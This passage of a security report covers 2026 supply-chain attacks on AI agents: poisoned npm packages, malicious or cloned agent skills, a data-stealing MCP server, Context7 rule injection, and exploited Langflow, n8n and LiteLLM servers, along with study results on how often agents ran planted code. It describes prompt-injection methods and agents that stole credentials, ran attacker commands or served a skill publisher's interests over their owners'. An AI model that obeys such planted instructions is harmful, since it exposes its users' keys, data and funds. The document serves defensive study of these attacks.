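Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, describes the PromptMink campaign in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (2026). The attackers published packages that appeared useful for cryptocurrency projects, with documentation that made them look like a good choice, rather than waiting for a model to make a mistake.

The attackers used two layers of packages. The "bait" packages offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Each had a long list of dependencies. Most were popular and genuine, but one was a malicious "payload" package. Anyone who installed the bait also installed the payload as a transitive dependency.

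Keeping the payload in a separate package let the attackers preserve the bait's reputation when somebody discovered a payload. After npm removed one payload package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and changed the bait to install it. Pezo counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. At first the payload stole configuration files, which often contain keys. Later versions also copied entire projects and gave the attackers remote access to some machines.

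One victim was an autonomous trading agent called openpaw-graveyard. On 28 February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added a bait package to its code, exposing the cryptocurrency wallets of anyone who ran it. A month earlier, an agent on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had described using the same bait package to create a cryptocurrency.

Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, based on its targets, servers and patience. Amazon linked other attacks on npm packages to a different group, Sapphire Sleet. In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, AWS (2026) warns about slopsquatting, which it expects to become more useful to attackers as agents install more software without a person checking.

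Pezo believes the bait was aimed mainly at coding agents. An attacker can ask the models that victims use which package they would choose, then revise the documentation until the models choose the malicious one. Testing a trick this way on human developers is much harder. But the evidence that agents were the main target is largely the style of the documentation and these two examples. Claude's name on the commit also doesn't show whether the model found the package or a person asked for it.

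## ClawHub and postmark-mcp: malicious and vulnerable add-ons for agents

The PromptMink attackers had to get a package into somebody's code before it could do harm. Add-ons made for agents, such as skills and MCP servers, give attackers a shorter route, because the agent reads an add-on's instructions or results and acts on them. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, listed 48,682 skills by March 2026. In February, according to Snyk (2026), anyone with an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account could publish there. ClawHub did not review the skills or require authors to sign them.

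### What happens when an agent loads a skill

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, describe the process. Every skill contains a file called SKILL.md, which tells the agent when to use the skill and which command to run, with blanks for the details. Suppose a user asks an agent with a travel skill to book a trip that a manager approved by email:

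1. The agent reads SKILL.md and finds a booking command with a blank for the city.
2. It takes the city from the email and fills in the blank.
3. The software around the model runs the finished command on the user's machine, with the user's rights.
4. That software adds the command's output to the model's context, and the agent continues.

A malicious author can put harmful instructions in SKILL.md or harmful code in the skill's scripts. An honest author can also leave a flaw that lets someone run commands on the user's machine by sending an email. Some skills include a setup script. The surrounding software doesn't run it automatically, but the agent may run any setup command that SKILL.md recommends.

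### The first malicious skills

Attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to OpenSourceMalware, and a much larger batch over the following days. Koi (2026), a security company, then audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program among the prerequisites. On Windows, this program was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. On macOS, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities, and 29 had names similar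 to that of ClawHub's command-line tool.

Some of the other six skills hid their code better. Two offered a working prediction-market search but hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. The backdoor opened when somebody ran a search. A supposed weather skill sent OpenClaw's configuration file to webhook.site, which the Nx and agent-framework attackers also used.

Koi counted skills, not infected machines. It is also unclear how often agents installed the fake prerequisite themselves and how often people did. Some of the instructions were to paste a command into a terminal, a trick that works on people with no agent involved.

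### Why the counts differ

Later counts range from 76 malicious skills to more than 3,000. Snyk scanned two registries a few days after the first audit. In the spring, ESET (2026), another security company, examined a much larger collection from several repositories.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
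| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| ESET | March to May | 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |

Koi's two counts are the easiest to compare. In about two weeks, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but the registry nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell.

Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum because it includes only skills that people confirmed as malicious by hand. Its automated detectors flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. This is close to Koi's share, and ClawHavoc relied on such downloads, so the two companies may differ mainly in how much checking they require before they count a skill as malicious. According to Snyk's own results, the 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline are all the skills with any security flaw, including careless ones such as an API key left in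 the text. Of those, 534 had a critical flaw.

ESET classed another 25,000 skills as suspicious. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the reporting period. Most of the 900,000 skills came from outside ClawHub, so the low share of malicious ones doesn't show that ClawHub had become safer. By contrast, the security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

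These percentages don't measure how likely a user is to install a malicious skill. Attackers publish in bulk. Snyk traced more than 40 nearly identical skills to one account, and most of them may have had few users.

### Skills that passed ClawHub's screening

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, and one of these had an automated verdict of "Pass". A third hid its malicious instructions in a file padded with 22 MB of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

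The remaining two did not need conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's server, then recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill. The other got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. A scanner looking for stolen passwords would find little wrong with either, because the harm came from the agent serving someone else's interests instead of its owner's.

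ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them. These are only the ones the researchers found and described, so the count is a poor guide to how many others got through.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

An attacker can also wait until a skill has users before adding anything harmful. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a case from July 2026 on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July, somebody copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organization with a very similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July with files identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for credentials, including cloud keys and package-publishing tokens.

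The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They directed the agent to the setup guide only if Paperclip wasn't installed or running. Skills often split their instructions across files so that the agent doesn't have to read everything at once, but here someone who checked only the main file would have missed the malicious instruction. Some of the skills contained no such instruction and referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide.

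The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other in under an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks and repeatedly appeared on the registry's trending list. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

One of the PyPI packages also shows a limit of publishing through short-lived pipeline tokens. The attacker's GitHub repository contained harmless source code, but its release workflow instead published a malicious file the attacker had uploaded by hand.

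By 2 August the skills had 1.7 million installs in total, which Zenity Labs warns is not a count of users. Several of the skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs, as would be expected if people usually installed the whole family together and the registry counted each skill separately. The number of installations may therefore have been closer to 300,000, some of them repeats by the same users. The attacker may also have inflated the counter, because one skill had 2,264 installs on its first recorded day, surprisingly many for a three-day-old copy.

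TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users who installed the skills have to delete them themselves. In November the security company AIR found a separate campaign that had been offering "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that one of these copies was still on skills.sh, with all three security audits marked as passed.

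### Flaws in honest skills

Li and colleagues studied flaws that authors accidentally leave in skills, and excluded deliberate malware. In March 2026 they copied all of ClawHub, which had 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors. About 44% of the skills contained code, and the rest were only text.

The researchers first ran automated detectors on every skill, looking for dependencies with publicly known flaws, flaws in the skill's own code, risky installation instructions, and credentials printed where the model would read them. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by the main detectors, and a second independently checked samples and all the code flaws. The detectors were often wrong. The researchers confirmed 315 of the 848 skills flagged for flaws in their own code, and only 22 of 433 for printed credentials.

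Of the skills whose dependencies the scanner could identify, 49.6% (1,555 skills) used a dependency version with a known flaw. In 78.3% of these skills, at least one flaw was public before the skill was published. Six months later, skill developers had removed the flawed dependency in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could recheck, although more than half of the affected skills had a new version.

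But a flaw in a library matters to this kind of attacker only if text the agent passes to the skill can reach the flawed function. That was possible in 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. Many skills listed packages they never used, or used a package without calling the flawed function. Even among the 47, most of the flaws could only crash the skill or needed an unusual setup.

Flaws in the skills' own code were much easier to reach. One skill sent passages from an e-book to a language model, prompted it to write a small program to find the chapters, and ran whatever the model returned. Someone who hid an instruction in the book could have run their own code on the reader's machine.

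### The sandbox and live-agent tests

The researchers next tried to exploit 40 of the flagged skills in a sandbox by feeding harmless test commands directly to them. The commands worked on 21 of the 22 skills with a flaw in their own code and on none of the 14 with a flawed dependency.

A real attacker has to get the input past the agent first, so the researchers also tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The attacker in this test controlled only outside content, such as an email or web page, and hid a command in it. The agent ran the hidden command with 97 of the skills (48.5%).

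In 95 of these 97 cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line without making it safe. The agent's tool ran commands through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. When certain punctuation marks part of a line as a command, the shell runs that part first. The attacker's command therefore ran before the skill started, so it made no difference how well the skill was written. In 56 of the 97 cases, the manual review had found no real flaw in the skill.

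To separate the two causes, the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks with a tool that starts a program directly and passes it the text as plain data, without a shell. The attack worked on only 10 skills (5.0% of the original 200), all of which had a confirmed flaw. In a repeat with the shell, 92 of the 97 attacks had worked.

| Test | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sandbox, flaw in the skill's own code | 21 of 22 |
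| Sandbox, flaw in a dependency | 0 of 14 |
| Live agent, any route | 97 of 200 |
| Live agent, through a flaw in the skill | 10 of 200 |

The model gave some protection, but not reliably. In a smaller trial, it tended to clean up a suspicious city name but pass on web addresses and dates unchanged. When the planted text also included an instruction to copy the value exactly, the model often did so.

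### What to fix first

The results suggest that makers of agent software should stop passing skill commands through a shell. That change prevented most of the attacks in the experiment without anyone repairing a skill. It is harder to apply to coding agents, which use a shell for much of their normal work, but these agents could still run skills separately. Li and colleagues also advise registries to address flaws in the skills' own code before warnings about dependencies, and to check skills when authors publish them, since few authors fix them afterward.

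The 3.0% figure covers accidental flaws that an attacker triggers by sending text through the agent, and the study excluded known malicious releases. A malicious dependency, such as the compromised LiteLLM, can do harm without such input, so the figure is not a reason to ignore dependencies.

The 48.5% also doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole, because the researchers drew the 200 skills from the under 2% of the registry already flagged for code flaws. Still, the attack worked with 43% of the sampled skills that turned out to have no such flaw, which suggests that many ordinary skills that take text from outside would be exposed too. The study didn't test any unflagged skills with the live agent, so its results don't show how many.

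The exact rates also depend on the agent. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. The larger GPT-4o, which the researchers tried on five skills, refused values that were recognizably code. The 5.0% rate may be too low, because another 18 skills failed only because they were missing a component that a complete installation would have included. The 14 dependency cases are too few for a precise rate, though the review of all 1,555 skills supports the same conclusion.

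### Experiments with malicious skills

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether agents would carry out attacks planted by a skill's author. Both assumed that the agent had already loaded the malicious skill, so their success rates don't reflect how hard it is to get someone to install it.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid malicious code in the examples and configuration templates of a skill's documentation. Coding agents tend to treat such examples as the correct way to do a task, so they may copy the malicious code into their own work and run it. The researchers wrote 81 of these skills by hand, used a model to expand them to 1,070, and tested them all on eight combinations of agent software and model.

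| Agent software | Model | Wrote or ran the malicious code | Ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% |

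How often a model ran the malicious code depended heavily on the software around it. GLM-4.7 ran it about 11 times as often in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own caution, as in Claude Code, which adds its own checks. Undisguised malicious instructions never worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, so disguising them helped the attacker there, though only modestly.

Two of the rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted runs that ended in technical errors as failed attacks. These made up about 61% of the runs with Codex and 65% of those with MiniMax in OpenHands. In the remaining runs, Codex ran the code about 10% of the time and MiniMax in OpenHands about 72%.

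In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills that contained no malicious code. They described what they wanted in ordinary language as a company rule, for example about keeping systems synchronized, and the agent wrote the harmful code itself. They combined 12 such skills with 50 harmless tasks. Half of the skills were designed to steal the machine's environment variables, and the other half to make the agent download and run an outsider's program.

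| Model | Goal | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Steal variables | 65.0% | 43.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Run a program | 39.7% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5 | Steal variables | 56.7% | 37.7% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5 | Run a program | 52.3% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Steal variables | 28.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Run a program | 67.3% | 64.3% | 61.7% |

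Two scanners that caught over 90% of skills made with the first study's method caught none of these, because there was no suspicious code to find. This is a serious problem for registries that depend on scanning, although a scanner that looks for suspicious requests in plain language might do better.

Liu and colleagues argue that more carefully trained models are more vulnerable because they are better at following complicated rules. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.4 mini leaked variables most often, but MiniMax ran the outsider's program about twice as often as GPT-5.4 mini did, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

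The higher rates in the second study don't prove that its method is stronger, because the researchers used different models and goals, and only 12 skills, each repeated across many tasks. Both teams worked in isolated test environments without the network restrictions that might stop stolen data from leaving a company's machine.

### postmark-mcp: a hidden copy of every email

MCP servers can be malicious too. In September 2025, researchers at Koi discovered that one called postmark-mcp was copying its users' emails to its author. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The server's author, who had no connection to Postmark, had copied the code from the company's official server and published it on npm under the same name.

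The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the author's address in the BCC field of every email. The agent still sent each email correctly, and neither the sender nor the recipient could see the extra copy. The author did not need to steal the Postmark credential, because the server already had permission to use it. The emails left through Postmark as usual, so a company watching its network for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen nothing odd.

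Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package and that it was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These figures are rough, since Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The package's author deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding email until somebody removed them.

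### Smithery: one flaw, thousands of servers

Some owners use a hosting service such as Smithery instead of running MCP servers themselves. Anyone could submit a server to Smithery, along with a setting that named the folder to build it from. In June 2025, GitGuardian found that Smithery did not check whether this folder was inside the submitted project, so a submitter could name a folder on Smithery's own build machine and obtain the files in it.

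One of those files held a token for the cloud provider that ran Smithery's servers. The token had far more permissions than the build machine needed and gave control of more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. GitGuardian showed that an attacker could have run commands on these servers and read the API keys that users' agents sent to them. None of those users had installed anything malicious or made a mistake in their settings.

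Smithery fixed the flaw and replaced the token within days, and GitGuardian knew of no attacker who had used it. Like an AI gateway, Smithery held many customers' credentials in one place.

### Context7: instructions delivered with the documentation

Upstash's Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It also let a library's owner write custom rules for agents, such as advice on which functions to use. Early in 2026, the security company Noma found that Context7 passed these rules to agents along with the documentation, without checking them. Anyone could register a library, so an attacker could register one and write a prompt injection as a rule.

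In Noma's demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent for ordinary help with a library that the researchers had registered. The agent received the planted rule from Context7, then searched for files containing credentials, sent their contents to a place the researchers controlled, and deleted files on the developer's machine. Upstash fixed the flaw in February 2026, and Noma reported no sign that attackers had exploited it.

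Context7's server was genuine and worked as designed, so checking its own code for malware would not have revealed such an attack. Pinning its version would not have helped either, because the rules came from Upstash's service each time an agent asked for documentation.

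## Langflow and n8n: agent orchestrators open to the internet

A malicious skill or MCP server can do harm only after somebody installs it or connects an agent to it. But an attacker can send instructions directly to an orchestrator that is open to the internet. Attackers did this throughout 2026 to Langflow, an open-source orchestrator that IBM now owns. In January 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in n8n, a workflow automation program that can also run agents.

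People build workflows in both programs by connecting boxes on a screen. In n8n, each box performs an action such as requesting data or sending an email, according to SonicWall. A box in Langflow can contain Python code written by the user. The *May 7 Advisory* from Censys, a company that scans the internet, calls accepting such code a core feature. Letting a visitor run code would be a serious flaw on most websites, but an orchestrator runs its users' code on purpose, so sometimes only a login check stops an intruder from running code too.

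The same server often stores the agents' credentials, so an attacker who controls it comes close to controlling the agents. Langflow servers hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database connections, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an analysis by the cloud security company Sysdig. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* lists Google Drive, Salesforce, OpenAI and release pipelines among the systems n8n connects to.

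### Login settings, public addresses and software flaws

Langflow has an auto-login setting that treats every visitor as a signed-in user. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that Langflow "ships with login disabled by default". Until the owner turns login on, anyone who can reach the server can run code on it just as the owner can, without exploiting a software flaw.

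This matters little on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but many owners put Langflow on a public address. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity point out in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, that Langflow's first deployment option is a service on the internet. It includes a page where outsiders can try a workflow without installing anything or having a key. Sherlock adds that in 2025 teams set up Langflow, n8n and similar tools for prototypes, gave them public addresses for demonstrations, and left them running with nobody responsible for updates.

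A software flaw can let outsiders in even if the owner requires a login. For example, Langflow lets owners publish a workflow for people without accounts to use. In versions with the flaw CVE-2026-33017 (a CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw), a visitor could submit a changed version of that workflow containing their own Python code, and Langflow would run the code.

Whether an attacker can exploit a flaw may also depend on the login setting. In May 2026 Unit 42 saw an attacker try CVE-2026-33017 on a public server running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because the owner had turned auto-login off and the attacker had no public workflow to use. Another flaw, CVE-2026-5027, let a user who uploaded a file save it anywhere on the server, which was enough to take over the machine. Sandle (2026), in *Langflow flaw*, reports that a single request with no credentials could exploit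 it because Langflow did not require a login by default.

### Attacks before and after a fix

In late August 2026, VulnCheck listed twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had used, and it had added eleven of them that year. The table gives the history of five of them and of CVE-2026-0768, which attackers began using days after VulnCheck published the list.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Fixed | First known exploitation |
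|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9 April 2025 | Version 1.3.0 | 12 April 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | December 2025 | 23 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | By 14 May 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 27 March 2026 | Version 1.9.0, 14 April 2026 | 20 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | By 13 July 2026 | Version 1.7.1, before 14 April 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January 2026 | No confirmed fix; stricter code checks on 1 September 2026 | 29 August 2026 |

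Attackers moved fastest on CVE-2026-33017. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it 20 hours after Langflow published its advisory. Nobody had published working attack code by then, so the attackers must have worked from the advisory's description. It is unclear whether a fixed version was available that day, and Sysdig, in its advice at the time, allowed that there might not be one.

With other flaws, owners had weeks or months to update. Langflow fixed CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, but on 29 May the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) still warned of active attacks. The flaw was an origin validation error, meaning Langflow didn't properly check which website a request came from. Such a flaw can let a malicious web page send requests through the browser of someone with access, so hiding the server from the public internet may not be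 enough.

CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone read files from a Langflow server, including the key it uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with that key can make a valid token without a password, so turning on the login doesn't keep them out. Updating Langflow doesn't invalidate a stolen key, and CrowdSec tells owners to replace it. Langflow had fixed the flaw by April, but requests matching the attack came from 275 IP addresses between 19 and 31 August.

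Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws. In April 2026 an attacker entered one of VulnCheck's decoy servers through CVE-2025-3248, about a year after the flaw was fixed. Social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks the flaw, describe another such attack in November 2026, from an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign using AI agents.

The maintainers were sometimes slow to respond. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenable, which discovered CVE-2026-5027, tried to contact them three times in January and February before going public. Hexnode dates the disclosure to 27 March and says version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw. The Stack reports that the fix took six months, but CrowdSec dates version 1.9.0 to 14 April, which would make the wait about three months.

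CVE-2026-0768 had the longest history. According to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers, reported the flaw in July 2025 and published it in January 2026. Langflow still had not announced a fix when attacks began on 29 August. It tightened the relevant checks in its 1 September releases without mentioning the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative had confirmed the flaw only in versions up to 1.4.2, and Langflow had reached version 1.11.5 by late August, so recently updated servers may have been safe, but Langflow had not confirmed this.

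CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2025-3248 both involve the Langflow function that checks whether a user's code is valid. Censys explains that this function accepted only imports and function definitions. Python normally doesn't run the body of a function until something calls it, but it runs some other parts of the definition as soon as the function is defined, and an attacker could put commands there. Version 1.3.0 was supposed to fix this, and it is unclear why version 1.4.2 still had a similar flaw. Auto-login may be part of the reason, because a login requirement doesn't protect a server that logs in every visitor automatically.

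Owners who installed version 1.12.0 on September's advice soon had to update again. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes an IBM bulletin of 28 October on four more flaws, two of which outsiders could exploit without an account. A third let someone with a basic account get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit code containing operating-system commands. The four flaws affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only remedy IBM offered was to install 1.13.0.

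Attacking an old version also takes less skill than it used to. Ferris's *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (2026) reports that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing whether known attacks work, gained six Langflow modules in October, five of them for critical remote code execution flaws. A few days earlier, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) had reported attempts to exploit one such flaw.

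### What decoy servers can show

VulnCheck's evidence comes largely from decoys, which are real, vulnerable copies of Langflow that the company puts online and monitors. The decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the twelve flaws. This proves that the attacks work against the real software, and monitoring the decoys also lets VulnCheck see what intruders do once inside.

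The figure doesn't show how many organizations lost anything, or how many attackers there were. One automated scanner can attack the same decoy thousands of times. Holm Security reports that VulnCheck saw over 360 attempts to exploit CVE-2026-0768 in about three days, from only about 20 addresses. Sysdig saw attacks from six addresses in the first 48 hours after the advisory on CVE-2026-33017. Four of them sent identical code and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers.

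Decoys also give only the latest possible date for a first attack, since earlier attacks may have gone unseen. VulnCheck added CVE-2026-5027 to its list of exploited flaws on 8 June. Records from its decoy show that an intruder had used the flaw to get in on 20 May, but its engineers didn't investigate that machine until 8 June. Other dates in the table that come from VulnCheck's list could be late for the same reason.

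Many organizations instead rely on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which sets deadlines for federal agencies to install fixes. CISA included only six of VulnCheck's twelve, and it was often slower. It took 118 days longer than VulnCheck to add CVE-2025-34291 and 157 days longer to add CVE-2026-0770, another remote code execution flaw, so an owner who waited for CISA would have been exposed to known attacks for months.

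### How many Langflow servers are exposed

Estimates of the number of exposed servers range from under a hundred to more than 74,000.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,156 | May 2025 | Servers that Censys found online |
| 84 | May 2026 | Servers that an attacker's search found, according to Unit 42 |
| About 7,000 | June 2026 | Servers in Censys data, including old scan results |
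| Over 74,000 | June 2026 | ProCircular's figure, with no published method |
| "Hundreds" | August 2026 | Servers that VulnCheck found both active and vulnerable |

In the same month, press reports put the number of exposed Langflow instances at both 7,000 and 74,000. Hexnode notes that the 7,000 includes historical scan results, so the number online at any one time was presumably lower. Sandle reports ProCircular's figure of 74,000 without explaining how the company counted. Scanning services can record one machine several times if it changes its address or answers on more than one port, and a loose search may match any page that mentions Langflow. These effects could produce a tenfold difference, but nobody can confirm that without knowing ProCircular's method. The Censys figure is the safer upper limit.

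An exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable. The Censys count from May 2025 includes servers that show visitors a login page. Of its 1,156 servers, 360 ran a version vulnerable to CVE-2025-3248, 287 ran version 1.3.0, and the versions of the other 509 were unknown. More than half of those with a known version were still vulnerable four weeks after the disclosure. Some of the servers in later counts may be decoys, since Sysdig alone put a group of vulnerable Langflow machines online in March.

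On this evidence, attackers could find perhaps a few thousand Langflow servers and break into hundreds of them. That is a small number for internet software, but each server may hold credentials for several other systems.

### What intruders did next

On 5 May 2026, an intruder began using an Amazon cloud key 12 minutes after first contacting the Langflow server that held it. Clark (2026), in *NATS-as-C2*, an analysis for Sysdig, gives the sequence in UTC:

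| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 09:09 | First contact with the Langflow server |
| 09:12 | Enters through CVE-2026-33017 and copies the environment variables, including an Amazon key |
| 09:21 | Amazon accepts the first request made with the key |
| 09:21–13:39 | Queries 11 Amazon services and tries to run AI models |
| 14:03 | Returns to Langflow and tries to install a credential-hunting program |

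Most of the requests to Amazon were attempts to find out who owned the key, which files and machines it exposed, and how much was being spent on the account. Clark also describes repeated attempts to run models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, at the account owner's expense. Wiz saw similar abuse, known as LLMjacking, after LiteLLM's compromised October release.

The program the intruder tried to install searches websites where developers share snippets of code for more credentials, then checks whether the Amazon and AI keys it finds still work. Clark points out that finding both kinds of key in one search gives the attacker two sources of income. Earlier the same day, the intruder had also looked for the master key of a LiteLLM server.

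The two intruders Reiter and colleagues followed worked more slowly. One entered a decoy through CVE-2026-5027 on 20 May, installed remote-access software and a task that restarted every hour, and on 30 May ran a program that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. The other was already inside a different decoy by 22 April, started mining cryptocurrency on 29 May, and switched off the machine's security log on 10 June. Two weeks later, this intruder used Langflow itself to run a workflow that scanned for other targets.

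Holm Security reports that the attackers who exploited CVE-2026-0768 looked for Langflow's signing key and administrator password, as well as cloud, OpenAI and SSH keys. The signing key would have let them return through the normal login.

Besides reselling a victim's AI account, intruders can use it to help with the attack. Unit 42 describes a separate intrusion in which an attacker who worked with AI agents used the victim's AI services this way. The victim paid for the models, and the attacker's traffic looked like ordinary business use.

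None of these accounts describes an intruder giving new orders to a victim's agents, such as telling a support agent to issue refunds. Decoys are unlikely to reveal such attacks because they have no customers and no agents doing real work. Keys are also easier to exploit than agents for a criminal who attacks many servers automatically, because learning what one company's agents do takes time.

### n8n: reading a file to get everything else

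The data security company Cyera discovered the n8n flaw, CVE-2026-21858, and named it Ni8mare. According to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026), the attack requires a web form that accepts file uploads, which n8n users can add to a workflow. n8n keeps an internal record of where it stores each uploaded file. Vulnerable versions didn't check that a request to the form was an upload, so an attacker could send a different kind of request that replaced this record with one pointing to another file on the server. n8n then handled that file as if the attacker had uploaded it, and in some workflows the attacker could read its contents.

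A flaw that lets an attacker read files is less serious than one that lets them run commands, but on an n8n server it can lead to the same result. n8n encrypts the credentials in its database but has to decrypt them each time a workflow uses them, so it needs the encryption key whenever it is running. In a standard installation, the key and the database are files in the same folder. An attacker who can read one can usually read the other, and can then decrypt every stored credential on their own computer.

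The same files help the attacker take over n8n itself. According to SonicWall, the attacker can use them to forge an administrator's session and, in some cases, run commands on the server. One public version of the attack used a second flaw, CVE-2025-68613, to escape n8n's restrictions on workflow code.

Encryption still protects a database that an attacker obtains without the key, for example from a misplaced backup. An owner can also keep the key in a separate secrets store, so that reading files on the n8n machine no longer reveals it. However, an attacker who can run commands on that machine can usually fetch the key the same way n8n does.

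n8n released the fix in version 1.121.0 on 18 November 2025, and the advisory followed on 7 January. Owners who install every update had 50 days of protection before the details came out. Those who install only urgent updates had no reason to hurry, since, as The Stack puts it, n8n had patched the flaw "quietly". Cyera's other advice was to keep n8n off the public internet and require a login for every form.

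Cyera estimated that 100,000 n8n servers were potentially exposed, while the search in Unit 42's report found 647,017 in May 2026. The two figures probably measure different things. Neither measures how many servers someone could attack through this flaw, which requires a vulnerable version and a form that accepts files from strangers. Nobody can tell from a list of servers which ones have such a form, because that depends on what each owner has built.

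### Flaws in the LiteLLM gateway server

Attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM's gateway server in 2026, in addition to publishing the compromised releases of March and October. In late April they began exploiting CVE-2026-42208, days after it became public. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited*, explains that the flaw was in the code that checks a caller's API key. An outsider could put database commands in the key to read or change the gateway's database, where LiteLLM often keeps its provider keys. In June, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, CISA confirmed attacks on another flaw, which let attackers run commands on the server. Zenity Labs' decoys recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit a remote code execution flaw, CVE-2026-40217, on the day LiteLLM fixed it. Agile Brand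 Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* adds that some intruders used exposed AI systems as free computing power, and one group ran a whole multi-agent workflow through them.

### An AI agent looks for open orchestrators

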